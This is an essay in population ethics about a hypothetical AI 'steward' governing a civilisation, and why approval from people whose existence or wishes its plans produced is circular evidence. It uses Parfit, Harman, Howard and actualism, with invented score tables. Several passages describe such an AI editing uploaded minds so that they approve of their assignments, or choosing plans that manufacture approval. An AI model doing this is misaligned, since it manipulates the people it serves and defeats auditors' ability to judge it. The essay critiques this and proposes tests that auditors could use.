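# Circular approval when a governing AI shapes which people exist and what they want

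## How a governing AI affects who exists and what they want

A steward is an AI system that governs a civilization and whose makers sincerely intend it to serve the people who live there. No such system exists yet. If one governed for centuries, its policies would affect which citizens exist and what they want.

The later people a steward serves are called its descendants. They include people born in the usual way, uploads (running computer models of particular human brains), copies of uploads, and technologically enhanced people. A plan is any course of action open to the steward that affects who its descendants are and what they want. If the steward defends a plan by citing the approval of the people living under it, the defence can be circular, because the plan produced those people or their wishes. A plan that wins approval in this way is self-validating. Two older philosophical problems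 underlie this circularity: the non-identity problem, about people who owe their existence to the choice being judged, and the problem of adaptive preferences, about people whose wishes have shrunk to fit their circumstances.

### What a steward can change

A steward can change who is born through ordinary policy. If it raises the age at which couples qualify for a housing grant from twenty-four to twenty-eight, many couples will have their first child some years later, and it will be a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. The steward can influence selection more directly by paying for in vitro fertilization with genetic testing, which lets parents pick one embryo over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out that even without the testing, the technique very probably changes which child they have, because a different sperm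 cell is likely to reach the egg.

A governing AI could change who exists and what they want more quickly by creating digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe that anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so population changes that take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. A governing AI that needed more engineers could run five thousand copies of one good engineer. It could also create new minds from scratch and choose what they want. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist and a mind that wants someone to press a particular red button at least once.

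Enhancement changes people who are already alive. A steward might offer the crews of long space voyages a treatment that removes boredom. Crew members who used to want variety would stop wanting it, and would probably report that the voyage was going well.

Education also changes what people want, and can lead them to want more. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A steward in charge of the schools could run such a programme, or one that taught people to ask for less.

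The daily environment is the hardest to notice of the ways a governing AI can shape what people want, since nobody has to teach or treat anyone. If the AI houses everyone in dense cities, after some decades very few residents may ask for a farm.

### Different policies, different people

The non-identity problem is the difficulty of saying whom a choice wrongs when the people affected would not have existed without it and have lives worth living. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) starts from the fact that each person grew from one particular egg and sperm cell. If a person's parents had conceived a month earlier or later, different cells would have met and that person would never have existed.

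The choice between two policies that affect daily life across a whole society changes who meets whom, who marries, and when couples conceive. The differences spread with each generation, and Parfit thinks it plausible that after one or two centuries, nobody in the community would have been born under the other policy. He asks how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

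His main case is a community that must choose between depleting certain resources and conserving them. Under Depletion, life over the next two centuries goes slightly better than it would have gone under Conservation. After that it goes much worse for many centuries, because people have to find substitutes for what their ancestors used up. This looks like a plain wrong to the later people. The argument that it wrongs none of them goes like this:

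1. The people who live centuries after Depletion are different people from those who would have lived after Conservation.
2. Their lives are much poorer than the lives Conservation would have made possible, but they are worth living.
3. Under Conservation, these particular people would never have existed.
4. A life worth living is not worse for the person who has it than never existing.
5. So Depletion makes none of them worse off.
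6. If a choice can be bad only by being bad for someone, their poorer lives give no reason against Depletion.

Step 4 holds whether or not causing a person to exist can benefit that person, which philosophers dispute. If it can, Depletion benefits the later people; otherwise, it still does not leave them worse off than they would have been. The step fails only for lives so bad that never existing would have been better, and by stipulation no one in the case has such a life.

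Parfit accepts steps 1 to 5 but rejects the principle in step 6. He argues that Depletion lowers the quality of life so much that there must be some moral reason against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers also think the problem shows that some intuition in this area is false, and they most often blame the idea that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody. They then have to explain what the objection to Depletion is. In *The Nonidentity Problem*, a revision of the same encyclopedia entry, Roberts (2024) still ranks the nonidentity problem among the most challenging in population ethics.

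Parfit distinguishes three kinds of choice, and how much of an answer there is depends on the kind. In a Same People Choice, the same individuals will exist whatever one does, and the ordinary idea of harm applies even across long stretches of time. Someone who leaves broken glass in a wood harms the child who steps on it a hundred years later. In a Same Number Choice, different individuals would exist, but the same number of them. The housing grant is an example if couples end up with as many children as before. For these cases, Parfit proposes that an outcome is worse if the people who live have a lower quality of life than the people who would have lived instead. In a Different Number Choice, the size of the population also varies, and his proposal does not apply. A choice between five thousand new engineers and none is an example if each copy is a new person. Parfit thought such choices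 needed a wider principle, which he called Theory X and had not yet found.

Parfit tests the middle category with two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. The first would test pregnant women and treat a condition that would otherwise leave the child with a handicap. The second would test women before conception and advise those with a different condition, which causes the same handicap, to wait two months to conceive, by which time it will have passed. Either programme would mean that 1,000 more children a year are born without the handicap. Cancelling the first would harm children it would have cured, but if the second is cancelled, the handicapped children would not otherwise have existed, so the cancellation does not make them worse off. Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile, and says that he knows some people who disagree but more who agree. If he is right,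 a steward cannot treat a loss of welfare as less serious merely because its plan also changed which people exist to bear it.

Parfit also thinks that ordinary decision-makers may ignore the effects of their choices on the identity and number of future people when nobody can predict those effects, as is true of most choices. They may then treat the choice as a Same People Choice. A steward has less of an excuse to do this when it screens embryos or starts copies of a known mind, because it can tell a good deal about the people it is bringing into existence.

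Parfit argues that appealing to future people's rights does not fully restore the complaint. He cites a letter to *The Times* from a middle-aged man whose mother had been fourteen when he was born. The man was angry that a politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. If someone said that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could answer that he waives the right. Parfit thinks the people living after Depletion might waive theirs too, but he concedes that nobody can assume they all would, so an appeal to rights keeps some force. It has none in the version of the case where the later people are much better off than people today even after the decline, because they can hardly claim a right to a still better life.

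The man's letter is much like the approval a governing AI would get from people who exist because of its choices. He is sincere and knows the facts. But the fact that he is glad to have been born does not settle whether his mother should have waited, because the child she would have had later, who would have had a better start, was never born and cannot give a view.

### Wishes that fit the options

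An adaptive preference is a wish formed in response to the options a person has. The usual illustration is La Fontaine's fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and declares them too green. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable to criticize utilitarianism, taken as the view that a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if someone shuts him out of the vineyard, since he thinks the grapes are sour, even though he thinks so because he cannot have them. In Elster's account, the fox is unaware that his preference has changed. Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, describes the change as a reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach.

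Sen's *The Standard of Living* (1985) makes a similar point about measuring how well people live. He imagines a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. In a survey of happiness, he would seem to be doing well. Asking whether he gets what he desires has the same problem, because people who expect disappointment limit their desires to what is feasible. Sen writes that the downtrodden "come to lack the courage to desire things" that better-placed people desire with confidence. He accepts desires as evidence of what a person values, but objects to using their strength to measure how well someone's life is going, especially when comparing people.

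Elster's definition is the narrower one. According to Nussbaum, it excludes wishes that come from learning, from deliberately shaping one's own character, and from manipulation by someone else. It therefore would not cover contentment that a steward deliberately trained into people. Sen's satisfied labourer, whose contentment may come from propaganda, is a better model for that case.

Adaptation seems to occur, but it seems unsafe to assume it whenever poor people say they are content. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, in which past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education chose to do so. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently* reports that richer people in India tend to report more illness in surveys than poorer people, although life expectancy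 and mortality data point the other way. Both findings fit adaptation, but both have other possible explanations. A sixteen-year-old from a poor family may want more schooling but need a wage, and richer people may see more doctors and so know of more of their illnesses. Robeyns quotes a review by David Clark that found only limited support for the adaptation argument, and she warns researchers against mistaking a practical constraint for a change of mind. Adapting is also not always a defect, and Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. It is a separate and harder question when a steward may discount a wish because of where it came from.

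### Losing the complainant and the complaint

An auditor still has some evidence to use when only one of these problems is present. The people born after Depletion cannot say that the plan made them worse off, but they can dislike the world they live in and demand that the steward repair it. With adaptation alone, people no longer want to complain, but the same people would have existed under another plan. If a steward's schools have taught a girl to expect little, she would have been better off under another plan, and someone may remember what she wanted when she was eight.

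Descendants who exist only because of a governing AI's plan cannot say that it made them worse off, since they would have had no life under another plan. This is the non-identity problem. If their wishes have also adapted to the plan, they may have no earlier wishes to judge it by and no present grievance. The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* notes that if people's preferences were infinitely adaptive, anything anyone did would satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy preferences would give no guidance. Human preferences are far less adaptive than that, but those of digital minds might not be. Shulman and Bostrom consider stricter accounts of welfare, on which a satisfied wish counts only if the person also endorses having it or feels joy when it comes true. They think a designed mind could probably meet these conditions too.

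A single act can affect both who exists and what they want. Suppose an archive holds the brain scan of a restless, sociable woman who agreed before her death that the governing AI could run it. The AI needs someone to watch a set of instruments alone for decades. Before running the scan for the first time, it edits the file so that the person who wakes enjoys solitude, finds the instruments absorbing and has no wish to leave. That person sincerely approves of the plan. Because the edit came before the first run, nobody awake in the archive ever lost a desire for company.

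Whether the edit wronged her depends partly on how much it changed. After a light edit, the woman who wakes is plausibly the woman in the scan, and the steward has changed her without asking. A deep edit may instead produce somebody new, who exists because of the edit and has a life worth living. Nobody can tell from the file where the boundary lies. Shulman and Bostrom note that radical changes to a human psyche risk destroying personal identity, and they leave open whether even an exact copy is a new person or a further instance of the old one. A decision rule based only on whether anyone is made worse off therefore wrongly favors deeper edits, because the case against the steward weakens as it rewrites the scan more thoroughly.

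*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests minimum standards for the kinds of digital mind that anyone may create. Sentient ones should be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and express a desire to leave their circumstances. These standards would protect an upload who wants to leave but has been silenced by the steward. They would do little for the woman at the instruments, who could ask to leave at any time but does not want to go.

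### Means that raise only one problem

Some means of influence raise only one of the two problems, at least to begin with.

| Means of influence | Changes who exists | Changes what a given person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of births | Yes | No |
| Selection of embryos | Yes | No, though the steward can select for temperament |
| Copying an upload without edits | Yes, if a copy is a new person | No |
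| Editing an upload before its first run | Yes, if the edit is deep | Yes, if the edit touches wishes |
| Enhancing a living person | No, unless the person does not survive the change | Often |
| Educating living people | No | Yes |
| Changing the daily environment of living people | No | Yes, gradually |

Copying minds without editing them alters nobody's wishes, but it can change overall approval as much as any conditioning could. If a steward has two uploaded engineers, one contented and one critical, and makes all five thousand copies from the contented one, approval among its engineers becomes almost unanimous, and an auditor who looks only for altered minds will find none.

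The entries for education and environment hold only for people alive when the policy begins. A school programme that leads its pupils to marry two years later also changes which children they will have. A change in the timing of births, listed in the first row, affects no one's wishes directly, but the children born as a result grow up with the options the steward has provided, which shape what they want. If a steward stays in power for several generations, most of its large plans will probably raise both problems, even those adopted for an unrelated purpose such as housing.

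## Testing whether a decision rule approves of itself

Descendants may approve of a plan because it produced them or their wishes, in which case the plan is self-validating, or they may approve because it is good. For example, if a steward mends a leaking reservoir, the descendants will approve, and so would almost anyone else who might have lived there. An auditor who knows only that the descendants approve cannot tell which explanation is right.

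One way to find out is to keep the plans fixed and change who judges them:

1. List the plans open to the steward.
2. For each plan, predict who would exist under it and what they would want.
3. Estimate how each of these groups would score every plan, including plans under which the group would never have existed. Do the same for the people alive now.
4. Suppose that the steward has adopted one of the plans, and apply its decision rule using the views of that plan's residents. Repeat this for every plan on the list.

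If the rule endorses each plan once the steward has adopted it, the rule approves of itself, and a steward that follows it will be right by the rule's standard whichever plan it picks. The scores in step 3 have to be predictions, because at most one group of future residents will ever live. An auditor should be wary if the only predictions come from the steward.

### Three plans for one habitat

Suppose a steward is choosing among three plans for settling a new habitat. Under Open, it brings up people of mixed temperaments and gives them a wide choice of work and ways of life. Under Content, it selects for placid temperaments and brings people up to want what the habitat already supplies. Under Driven, it selects and educates for ambition. Each plan produces 1,000 residents with lives worth living, and no one would exist under more than one plan.

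The table gives each group's average approval of each plan, from 0 (complete rejection) to 100 (complete approval). The numbers are invented to show how different rules behave.

| Group giving the score | Open | Content | Driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Open residents | 75 | 25 | 60 |
| Content residents | 40 | 98 | 15 |
| Driven residents | 50 | 10 | 65 |

Every group of residents ranks its own plan first. A rule of deference permits a plan if its own residents rank it first, so the steward may choose any of the three. The rule permits Content just as it permits Open, although nobody outside Content gives it more than 25.

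A steward could instead maximize self-approval, the approval a plan receives from the people who would exist under it. Self-approval is 75 for Open, 98 for Content and 65 for Driven, so the steward picks Content, which every other group ranks last. The steward would also have a reason to remove one more wish from the Content residents if doing so would raise their score to 99.

If the steward adopts Content, an auditor who arrives a century later can survey only one row of the table. The present people will have died, and the Open and Driven residents will never have lived. The residents who do exist sincerely give Content 98 and the alternatives 40 and 15. An actualist, who holds that only people who do or will in fact exist count, may reply that the missing residents' views never mattered. But even an actualist needs the other rows to explain why approval is so high, and they are best estimated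 before the steward acts.

A plan is not necessarily self-validating just because the people it produces rank it first. Open residents rank Open first, but so do present people, whom Open did not produce. No group outside Content ranks Content first. Past events shaped present people's wishes too, so their ranking is not a neutral standard, but it is useful because none of the three plans caused it.

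### Glad afterwards

People often reason from later approval in everyday life. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with an evening when she had to choose between working on her paper and going to a movie. She realized that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whether or not one feels happy.

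That reasoning looks good, but Harman finds reasoning of the same form in cases where it looks bad. The parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, must decide whether to give him a cochlear implant, which would let him understand speech. If they refuse, deafness will shape his friendships, interests and character, and both he and they will probably be glad they refused. A fourteen-year-old thinking of conceiving a child knows that she would love it and be glad she had it. A pregnant woman can argue against an abortion in the same way. Someone considering joining the Army Reserves in peacetime may expect to become tougher and more respectful of authority, and to value those traits once she has them.

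Harman traces the inference to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you reasonably believe that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you will then be no worse informed and no worse a judge of value, you should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth does not change in the meantime. But what a person can reasonably prefer does change, because it depends partly on whom she loves. The teenage mother can later admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer that this child exists. At fourteen she can predict that preference, but it gives her no reason to conceive, because she does not yet have this child to love.

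This objection holds even if the Content residents are neither deluded nor misinformed. They may reasonably prefer a world that contains themselves and their friends, but their score of 98 would still not show that the steward should have chosen Content.

The fourteen-year-old would also be glad if she waited. She would have a different child in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy, and would not wish him away. The same reasoning therefore supports both conceiving now and waiting. Harman argues that the girl can still choose wrongly, because her life will go so much better if she waits that it would be unreasonable not to. A steward that follows deference makes the mistake Harman describes when it infers that every plan is acceptable because each group would be glad of its own.

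Choosing the option that would leave people most glad does not help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, but once the child was born she would find it unbearable to think of the child not existing. If she has no fifth child she will be glad of that too, but less intensely, because prudence stirs less passion than love. She would therefore be gladder after making the worse choice. A steward that maximizes self-approval could make the same mistake, and it could also engineer how intensely people feel.

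### Consulting every future

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses decisions that people make for someone else, which is closer to a steward's position. In one supposedly true example, an old clown from the Fratellini family gratefully told French television viewers that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. Howard thinks it obvious that the father would not have been justified by correctly predicting his son's gratitude.

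According to Howard, the father's mistake is that he considers only the future in which he breaks the boy's legs. If he left them alone, the son would be glad of that too. And because the father deliberately narrowed his son's options, he cannot tell whether the clown's gratitude would reflect the value of clowning or a man making the best of his injury. This doubt does not apply to the gratitude of a son with sound legs.

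Howard proposes that a predicted attitude can justify a choice when the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Harman's choice to work instead of going to the movie meets this test, since she would be glad to have worked and sorry to have gone. The parents' decision about the implant does not, because Stevie would probably be glad either way. Howard concludes that Stevie's future attitudes don't settle the question, so his parents have to decide on other grounds. The two options may still differ greatly in value.

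Harman thinks it is worse to be deaf than to hear, while Howard does not see enough reason to believe Stevie's life would go better with the implant. They agree that his parents cannot settle which option is better for him by predicting that he will be glad of their choice.

In the habitat example, no group of residents would regret its own plan. Howard's condition therefore justifies none of the three plans, while Deference permits all three. Howard's reading seems right, because a method that would give the same answer for any plan on the list gives the steward no information about which to choose.

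The steward's case is also harder than Howard's cases in one respect. Stevie would exist with or without the implant, so his parents can at least compare two possible attitudes of the same child. In the steward's case, each row of residents in the table contains different people. Even if the Driven residents regretted Driven and the Open residents were glad of Open, the steward would be comparing different people's attitudes, and no resident would have been spared a worse life.

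### Judges whom the choice changes

The same difficulty appears in debates about nudges, which change how a choice is presented, for example through a warning or a default option, but leave people free to choose otherwise. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The criterion works well when people already know what they want. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) describes Luke, a heart patient who wants to take his medicine but forgets, and is very glad that his doctor sends him text messages.

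Another of Sunstein's characters, Mary, has no settled view about health insurance. If her employer automatically enrolls her in a cheap plan with limited coverage, she prefers that plan. If it instead enrolls her in an expensive, comprehensive one, she prefers that. Sunstein accepts that she will think herself better off either way, and that choosing between the defaults requires some analysis of her welfare. He still thinks the criterion rules some things out. For example, a cafeteria that puts salads at the front fails if its customers end up eating salad and disliking it. He admits that meeting the criterion may not be entirely comforting if a government does so by changing what people want, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

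Mary's preference is a small matter, but some experiences change what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* calls "core preferences". Philosophers call an experience transformative when it does this and also teaches a person something she could not otherwise have known. In L. A. Paul's best-known example, from *The Transformative Experience* (2014), a person has a single chance to become a vampire and asks her friends and family for advice. They have all become vampires already and tell her it is the best thing ever, so she has plenty of testimony, but none from anyone who stayed human.

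Paul and Sunstein applied this criterion to nudges in a 2019 paper. Pettigrew (2023) reports in *Nudging for changing selves* that they worried it often gives the wrong answer when a nudge leads to an experience that changes the judge's values. In his example, a man prefers to remain without children until the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child, his preference reverses, and afterwards he is glad of the nudge. The nudge meets the criterion, but it seems illegitimate because the government steered him away from what he wanted and changed what he wanted in the process.

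In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein argue that the criterion is indeterminate for life-changing decisions, since people might be happy with their choices either way. If the government asks only about the life it is promoting, it gets approval that it should not rely on, and if it asks about both lives, it gets approval of each. Paul and Sunstein think a direct assessment of welfare might decide between the lives, though they see serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared at all.

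An obvious repair is to ask people both before and after the choice, though Pettigrew shows that this can fail. In the habitat, it would favor Open, the only plan that both present people and its own residents rank first. In Pettigrew's example, another man values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will come to value life as a parent at only 12 and life without children at 8. He prefers parenthood before and after adopting, and if he never adopts, he will keep wishing that he had. Yet it seems better for him to live with that slight regret than to have a life he values at 12. Pettigrew instead proposes combining the values a person holds at different times.

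This example is also a problem for Howard's condition. The man would be glad if he adopted and would regret not adopting, so his attitudes favor adoption as Howard requires. Howard's condition leaves out how strongly people approve, with good reason, because the choice shapes the values by which they judge. Harman's mother of four shows why the strength of approval can mislead, but Pettigrew's unhappy parent suggests that a steward cannot disregard it entirely.

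### Parents and schools

If this kind of circularity counts against a steward, it may seem to count against parents too. They choose a child's language, food and school, and those choices help form the values of the adult who later thanks them. Howard accepts that this is often fine. Parents who insist on piano lessons expect their child to be glad of them one day, and the lessons will help cause that gladness. Gerald Dworkin, whom Howard quotes, describes parental paternalism as a wager that children will eventually see the wisdom of the restrictions.

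The comparison shows that forming someone's wishes without asking is not always wrong, since nobody can raise a child any other way, but it doesn't show that the child's later thanks justify it. Parents can defend piano lessons by saying that it is good to be able to read music. A steward can similarly defend its schools by pointing to what the pupils learn, without relying on their approval. A harder question is whether the approval of a steward's descendants is weaker evidence than that of grown children, because the steward has more foresight, more precise control, a larger population and no rivals.

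Parents can lose Dworkin's wager. Some people resent their piano lessons for life, which is partly why gratitude from others counts as evidence. A steward might know what its descendants will think before it acts. This foreknowledge alone does not undermine their approval as evidence, since anyone can foresee that people will like having clean water. But if the steward uses the forecast to choose between plans, it will tend to select whichever plan produces the most approval, and making people's lives better is only one way to produce it.

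Precise control makes this worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that eight in ten people who had a good upbringing approve of it as adults, and four in ten who had a bad one do too. An auditor who starts out thinking that a person's upbringing was equally likely to be good or bad, and then learns that the person approves of it, should raise the probability that it was good from one half to two thirds, or 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4). But if a steward can secure approval for 98 percent of its good plans and 98 percent of its bad ones, the probability stays at 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.98), or one half, so approval gives the auditor no evidence that a plan is good.

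Howard discusses Rawls's example of control at its most precise, in which a psychiatrist gives a patient a treatment, such as shock therapy, that replaces one of her philosophical beliefs with another. She later endorses both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thinks her endorsement is irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist acted rightly. Howard thinks Rawls dismisses it too quickly, because every value has some cause, and it matters how the treatment led her to approve. Her approval counts for little if the treatment simply implanted it, but it may count if she developed new values over time and can give independent reasons for them. Parents can rarely implant approval directly, but a steward that edits minds could. It could then determine what people say about their lives without changing anything else about those lives.

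Scale matters less than it seems to. A national curriculum already shapes millions of children, and one resident's approval is no more circular because 999 others share it. But if the same selection and schooling caused all 1,000 Content residents to approve, their answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand.

Children also hear views other than their parents' from grandparents, teachers, friends and books, and a court can overrule the family. According to *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), the philosopher Joel Feinberg compared the protector of a child's future rights to a trustee, who guards them partly against the child and presumably partly against parents who would violate them. He thought an impartial court should try to send the child into adult life with as many opportunities as possible. If a steward runs the schools, the media and the courts, nobody independent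 of it can play that role, and the descendants it shapes may never meet anyone who grew up differently.

A larger population and better forecasts mostly worsen problems that human institutions already have. Precise control without rivals can create a different kind of problem, because approval is guaranteed and nobody is left who would notice that it was. The steward need not be an AI. A sufficiently isolated sect could get close, and most people already discount the contentment of someone who grew up in one and has never seen anything else.

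### When later approval is still evidence

Harman thinks people should still consider whether they will be glad of a choice. Gladness is evidence that the choice was better, because usually the same fact explains both, as when a paper improves because its author stayed in to work on it. She says this evidence can be defeated if the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading information, or comes from love for a particular person or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Howard is more cautious, and would treat predicted gladness as doubtful until the decision-maker can point to a further fact that supports it.

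Howard's approach suits a steward better. The people a plan creates will almost always be attached to their own lives and to each other, so two of Harman's defeaters will usually be present from the start.

Approval is better evidence for a choice when the choice doesn't change what people want. Luke wanted to take his medicine before the reminders began. If a steward sends similar reminders, or repairs a water supply that people were already complaining about, their satisfaction is good evidence that it did something right.

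A group's opinion of plans that did not produce it also avoids this particular circularity. Content residents prefer Open to Driven by 40 to 15, Driven residents prefer Open to Content by 50 to 10, and Open residents prefer Driven to Content by 60 to 25. Present people agree with all three comparisons. This is some evidence for Open and against Content, but a steward could corrupt it by teaching each population to despise the alternatives, or by adding plans whose hypothetical residents admire Content.

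Even when the steward has been honest, agreement between groups does not prove that a plan is right. Harman doubts that reasoning from later approval goes wrong only when it justifies a choice by a fact that depends on having made it. Someone might be right to do something and reasonably wish afterwards that she hadn't, because the experience left her with an aversion. If she would also have been glad to have refrained, she would prefer having refrained whatever she did. Her preference would not depend on her choice, but it would still be a bad guide. Harman leaves open whether such aversions exist. If they do, the preferences in every row of a table could favor the same plan and all be mistaken.

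Disapproval is usually more informative than approval, at least when a plan was likely to make people approve. If the Content residents gave Content a score of 30 even though the steward had selected and raised them to be satisfied, an auditor should suspect that something was badly wrong. The same score from Driven residents would mean less, because ambitious people may find fault with any arrangement. Howard mentions Milo, the boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth* who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. His regret about either choice is not evidence that the other is better.

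Residents also know things about their lives that nobody else does. Howard recommends that hearing parents listen to deaf adults, whose experience they cannot easily imagine, and a steward should listen to residents for the same reason. It will learn most by asking about specifics. A Content resident's score of 98 for the plan is weak evidence about whether the steward should have chosen Content, but if she reports that the air filters fail every winter, the steward has as much reason to check them as if anyone else had reported it.

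## Deciding whose wishes count

When the steward defers to people's wishes, its choice of plan also determines whose scores it consults, so a plan can produce its own approval. One way to prevent this is to decide beforehand whose wishes count. The steward could consult the people alive now, the people who will in fact exist, everyone who might exist, or "the descendants", whoever they turn out to be.

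### People alive now

Under the simplest rule, the steward chooses the plan that present people score highest. They give Open 70, Driven 50 and Content 20, so the steward adopts Open. Their approval isn't circular, and an auditor can check the scores by asking them.

A rule that counts only present people's wishes gives descendants no say. Suppose the steward adds a plan called Heritage, which keeps present customs, dress and dialect in force permanently. Present people score it 85, and the people who would live under it score it 10. Under the rule, the steward chooses Heritage, and by the rule's standard it will be right to ignore any complaints from the people who live under the plan.

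"Alive now" also needs a definition if a steward governs for centuries. If it means alive at the founding, the founders' wishes bind people who live eight hundred years later. If it means alive at the time of each decision, later residents' wishes count, but circular approval can gradually return. Each generation might accept successors slightly more placid than itself, and after enough generations the steward could reach Content with consent at every step, even though the first generation would have given that outcome a score of 20.

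Present people's wishes may also rest on ignorance or haste. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should instead act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. The AI should act on these idealized wishes only where they agree. The extrapolation starts from the people alive when the AI starts work, so descendants count only if the idealized people would want them to.

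Idealization might rule out Heritage, since present people might stop wanting it if they understood how much its residents would hate it. It is less certain that they would still prefer Open. The table gives present people's current scores, but Yudkowsky's proposal needs another row for their idealized scores, which no survey can collect. Open leads Driven by only 20 points among present people, and better information could close that gap.

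The extrapolation could also become circular, because growing up together for longer is a kind of upbringing, and the AI would be running it. If what people end up wanting depends on the order in which they learn things, different extrapolations will produce different idealized people, each of whom may approve of the process that produced them. An auditor can test for this as for plans, by listing several reasonable ways to idealize present people and checking whether they all favor the same plan. If they do, the steward's choice of method has little effect on the answer. If they don't, Yudkowsky's requirement of agreement suggests that the AI should hold back, which is safer than guessing but leaves the habitat without a plan.

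### People who will in fact exist

An actualist would count the Heritage residents if the steward is in fact going to create them. Much of the view's appeal comes from an apparent asymmetry in the ethics of having children. Spencer illustrates it with two invented people in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*. It doesn't seem wrong to decline to create Joy, who would be happy, but it does seem wrong to create Misery, who would be miserable. Actualism explains the judgement about Joy, because if nobody creates her, she doesn't exist and so the decision isn't worse for her.

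Philosophers usually state actualism in terms of welfare, but it can also apply to approval. Spencer points out that an actual person can prefer a world in which she never exists, so a Content resident can coherently give Open a score. To use the view in the habitat, the steward has to combine the scores of present people, who exist whatever it does, with those of the residents it creates. The table below gives the two groups equal weight. Each row shows how the three plans score if the steward adopts the plan named on the left.

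| Plan adopted | Score of Open | Score of Content | Score of Driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5 | 22.5 | 55 |
| Content | 55 | 59 | 32.5 |
| Driven | 60 | 15 | 57.5 |

The philosopher Caspar Hare distinguished a strong and a weak form of actualism in *Voices From Another World* (2007). Under strong actualism, the people who actually exist judge every plan, including those the steward rejected. The right plan is therefore the one that scores highest in the adopted plan's row. Open is right if the steward adopts it, and so is Content, by 59 to 55. If the steward adopts Driven, it should have adopted Open, by 60 to 57.5.

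So strong actualism can rule out a plan, but it doesn't rule out Content. Content stops winning its own row only if present people carry more than about 54 percent of the weight. They would be a small minority of the people affected over several centuries, and it is hard to see how an actualist could justify giving them that much weight. If they carry none, whichever plan the steward adopts wins approval under strong actualism.

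Philosophers call this pattern normative variance, meaning that whether an act is permissible depends on whether the agent does it. Spencer writes C(a) for the set of options that are permissible if the agent chooses a. Normative variance occurs when C(a) and C(b) differ for some pair of available options a and b. Here C(Open) and C(Driven) contain only Open, while C(Content) contains only Content.

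John Broome, whom Spencer quotes, finds it "quite implausible that what one ought to do depends on what one does." Krister Bykvist raises a more practical worry. To find out whether an act is permissible, the agent would first have to know whether she will do it, and by then she has nothing left to deliberate about. Spencer replies that she can at least rule out every option that would be wrong if she chose it. If several remain, she has to pick one, like a donkey between two equal bales of hay.

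That may be a good answer for a couple wondering whether to have a child, but it is less reassuring for a steward. After ruling out Driven, the steward may pick either Open or Content. If it picks Content, an auditor applying strong actualism a century later would have to conclude that the steward had been obliged to do so.

### Repairs to actualism

Hare objects to what strong actualism implies when every option creates somebody miserable. Suppose the steward must create one of two people, each of whom would rather never have existed. Whichever person it creates, the view implies that it should have created the other. In a passage that Spencer quotes, Hare says the agent knows before deciding that it will do what it ought not to do, and that it ought to take the option it passes over.

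*The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2025) raises a related objection. If nobody creates Misery, her welfare doesn't count, so strong actualism implies that creating her would have been permissible. On this view, if a steward planned to create a population in torment and then decided against it, carrying out the plan would not have been wrong.

Under weak actualism, the people who would exist under a plan judge that plan, whether or not the steward adopts it. Creating Misery is then wrong whatever the agent does. In the habitat, Open and Content each score highest in their own rows, so both are permissible, and Driven is not. These verdicts do not depend on which plan the steward chooses, so normative variance disappears. But the rule is then just deference with present people's scores included. It also forbids too much when all the options are bad. If the steward must create either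 a miserable person or a far more miserable one, weak actualism forbids both. Campbell and Kaczmarek regard this as a serious problem, while Spencer is open to there being no permissible option in such a choice.

Daniel Cohen instead keeps strong actualism and adds a standard for agents who do not yet know what they will do. As Campbell and Kaczmarek explain it, wrongness comes in degrees, and the agent should take the option she can expect to be least wrong once she has taken it. She therefore creates the miserable person rather than the far more miserable one. Campbell and Kaczmarek are still troubled that she knows she will be doing something objectively wrong when the alternative is objectively right. If we measure a plan's wrongness in the habitat by how far it falls below the best score in its own row, Open and Content each have a wrongness of zero and Driven has a wrongness of 2.5.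 Cohen's standard gives the steward usable advice, but it permits Content.

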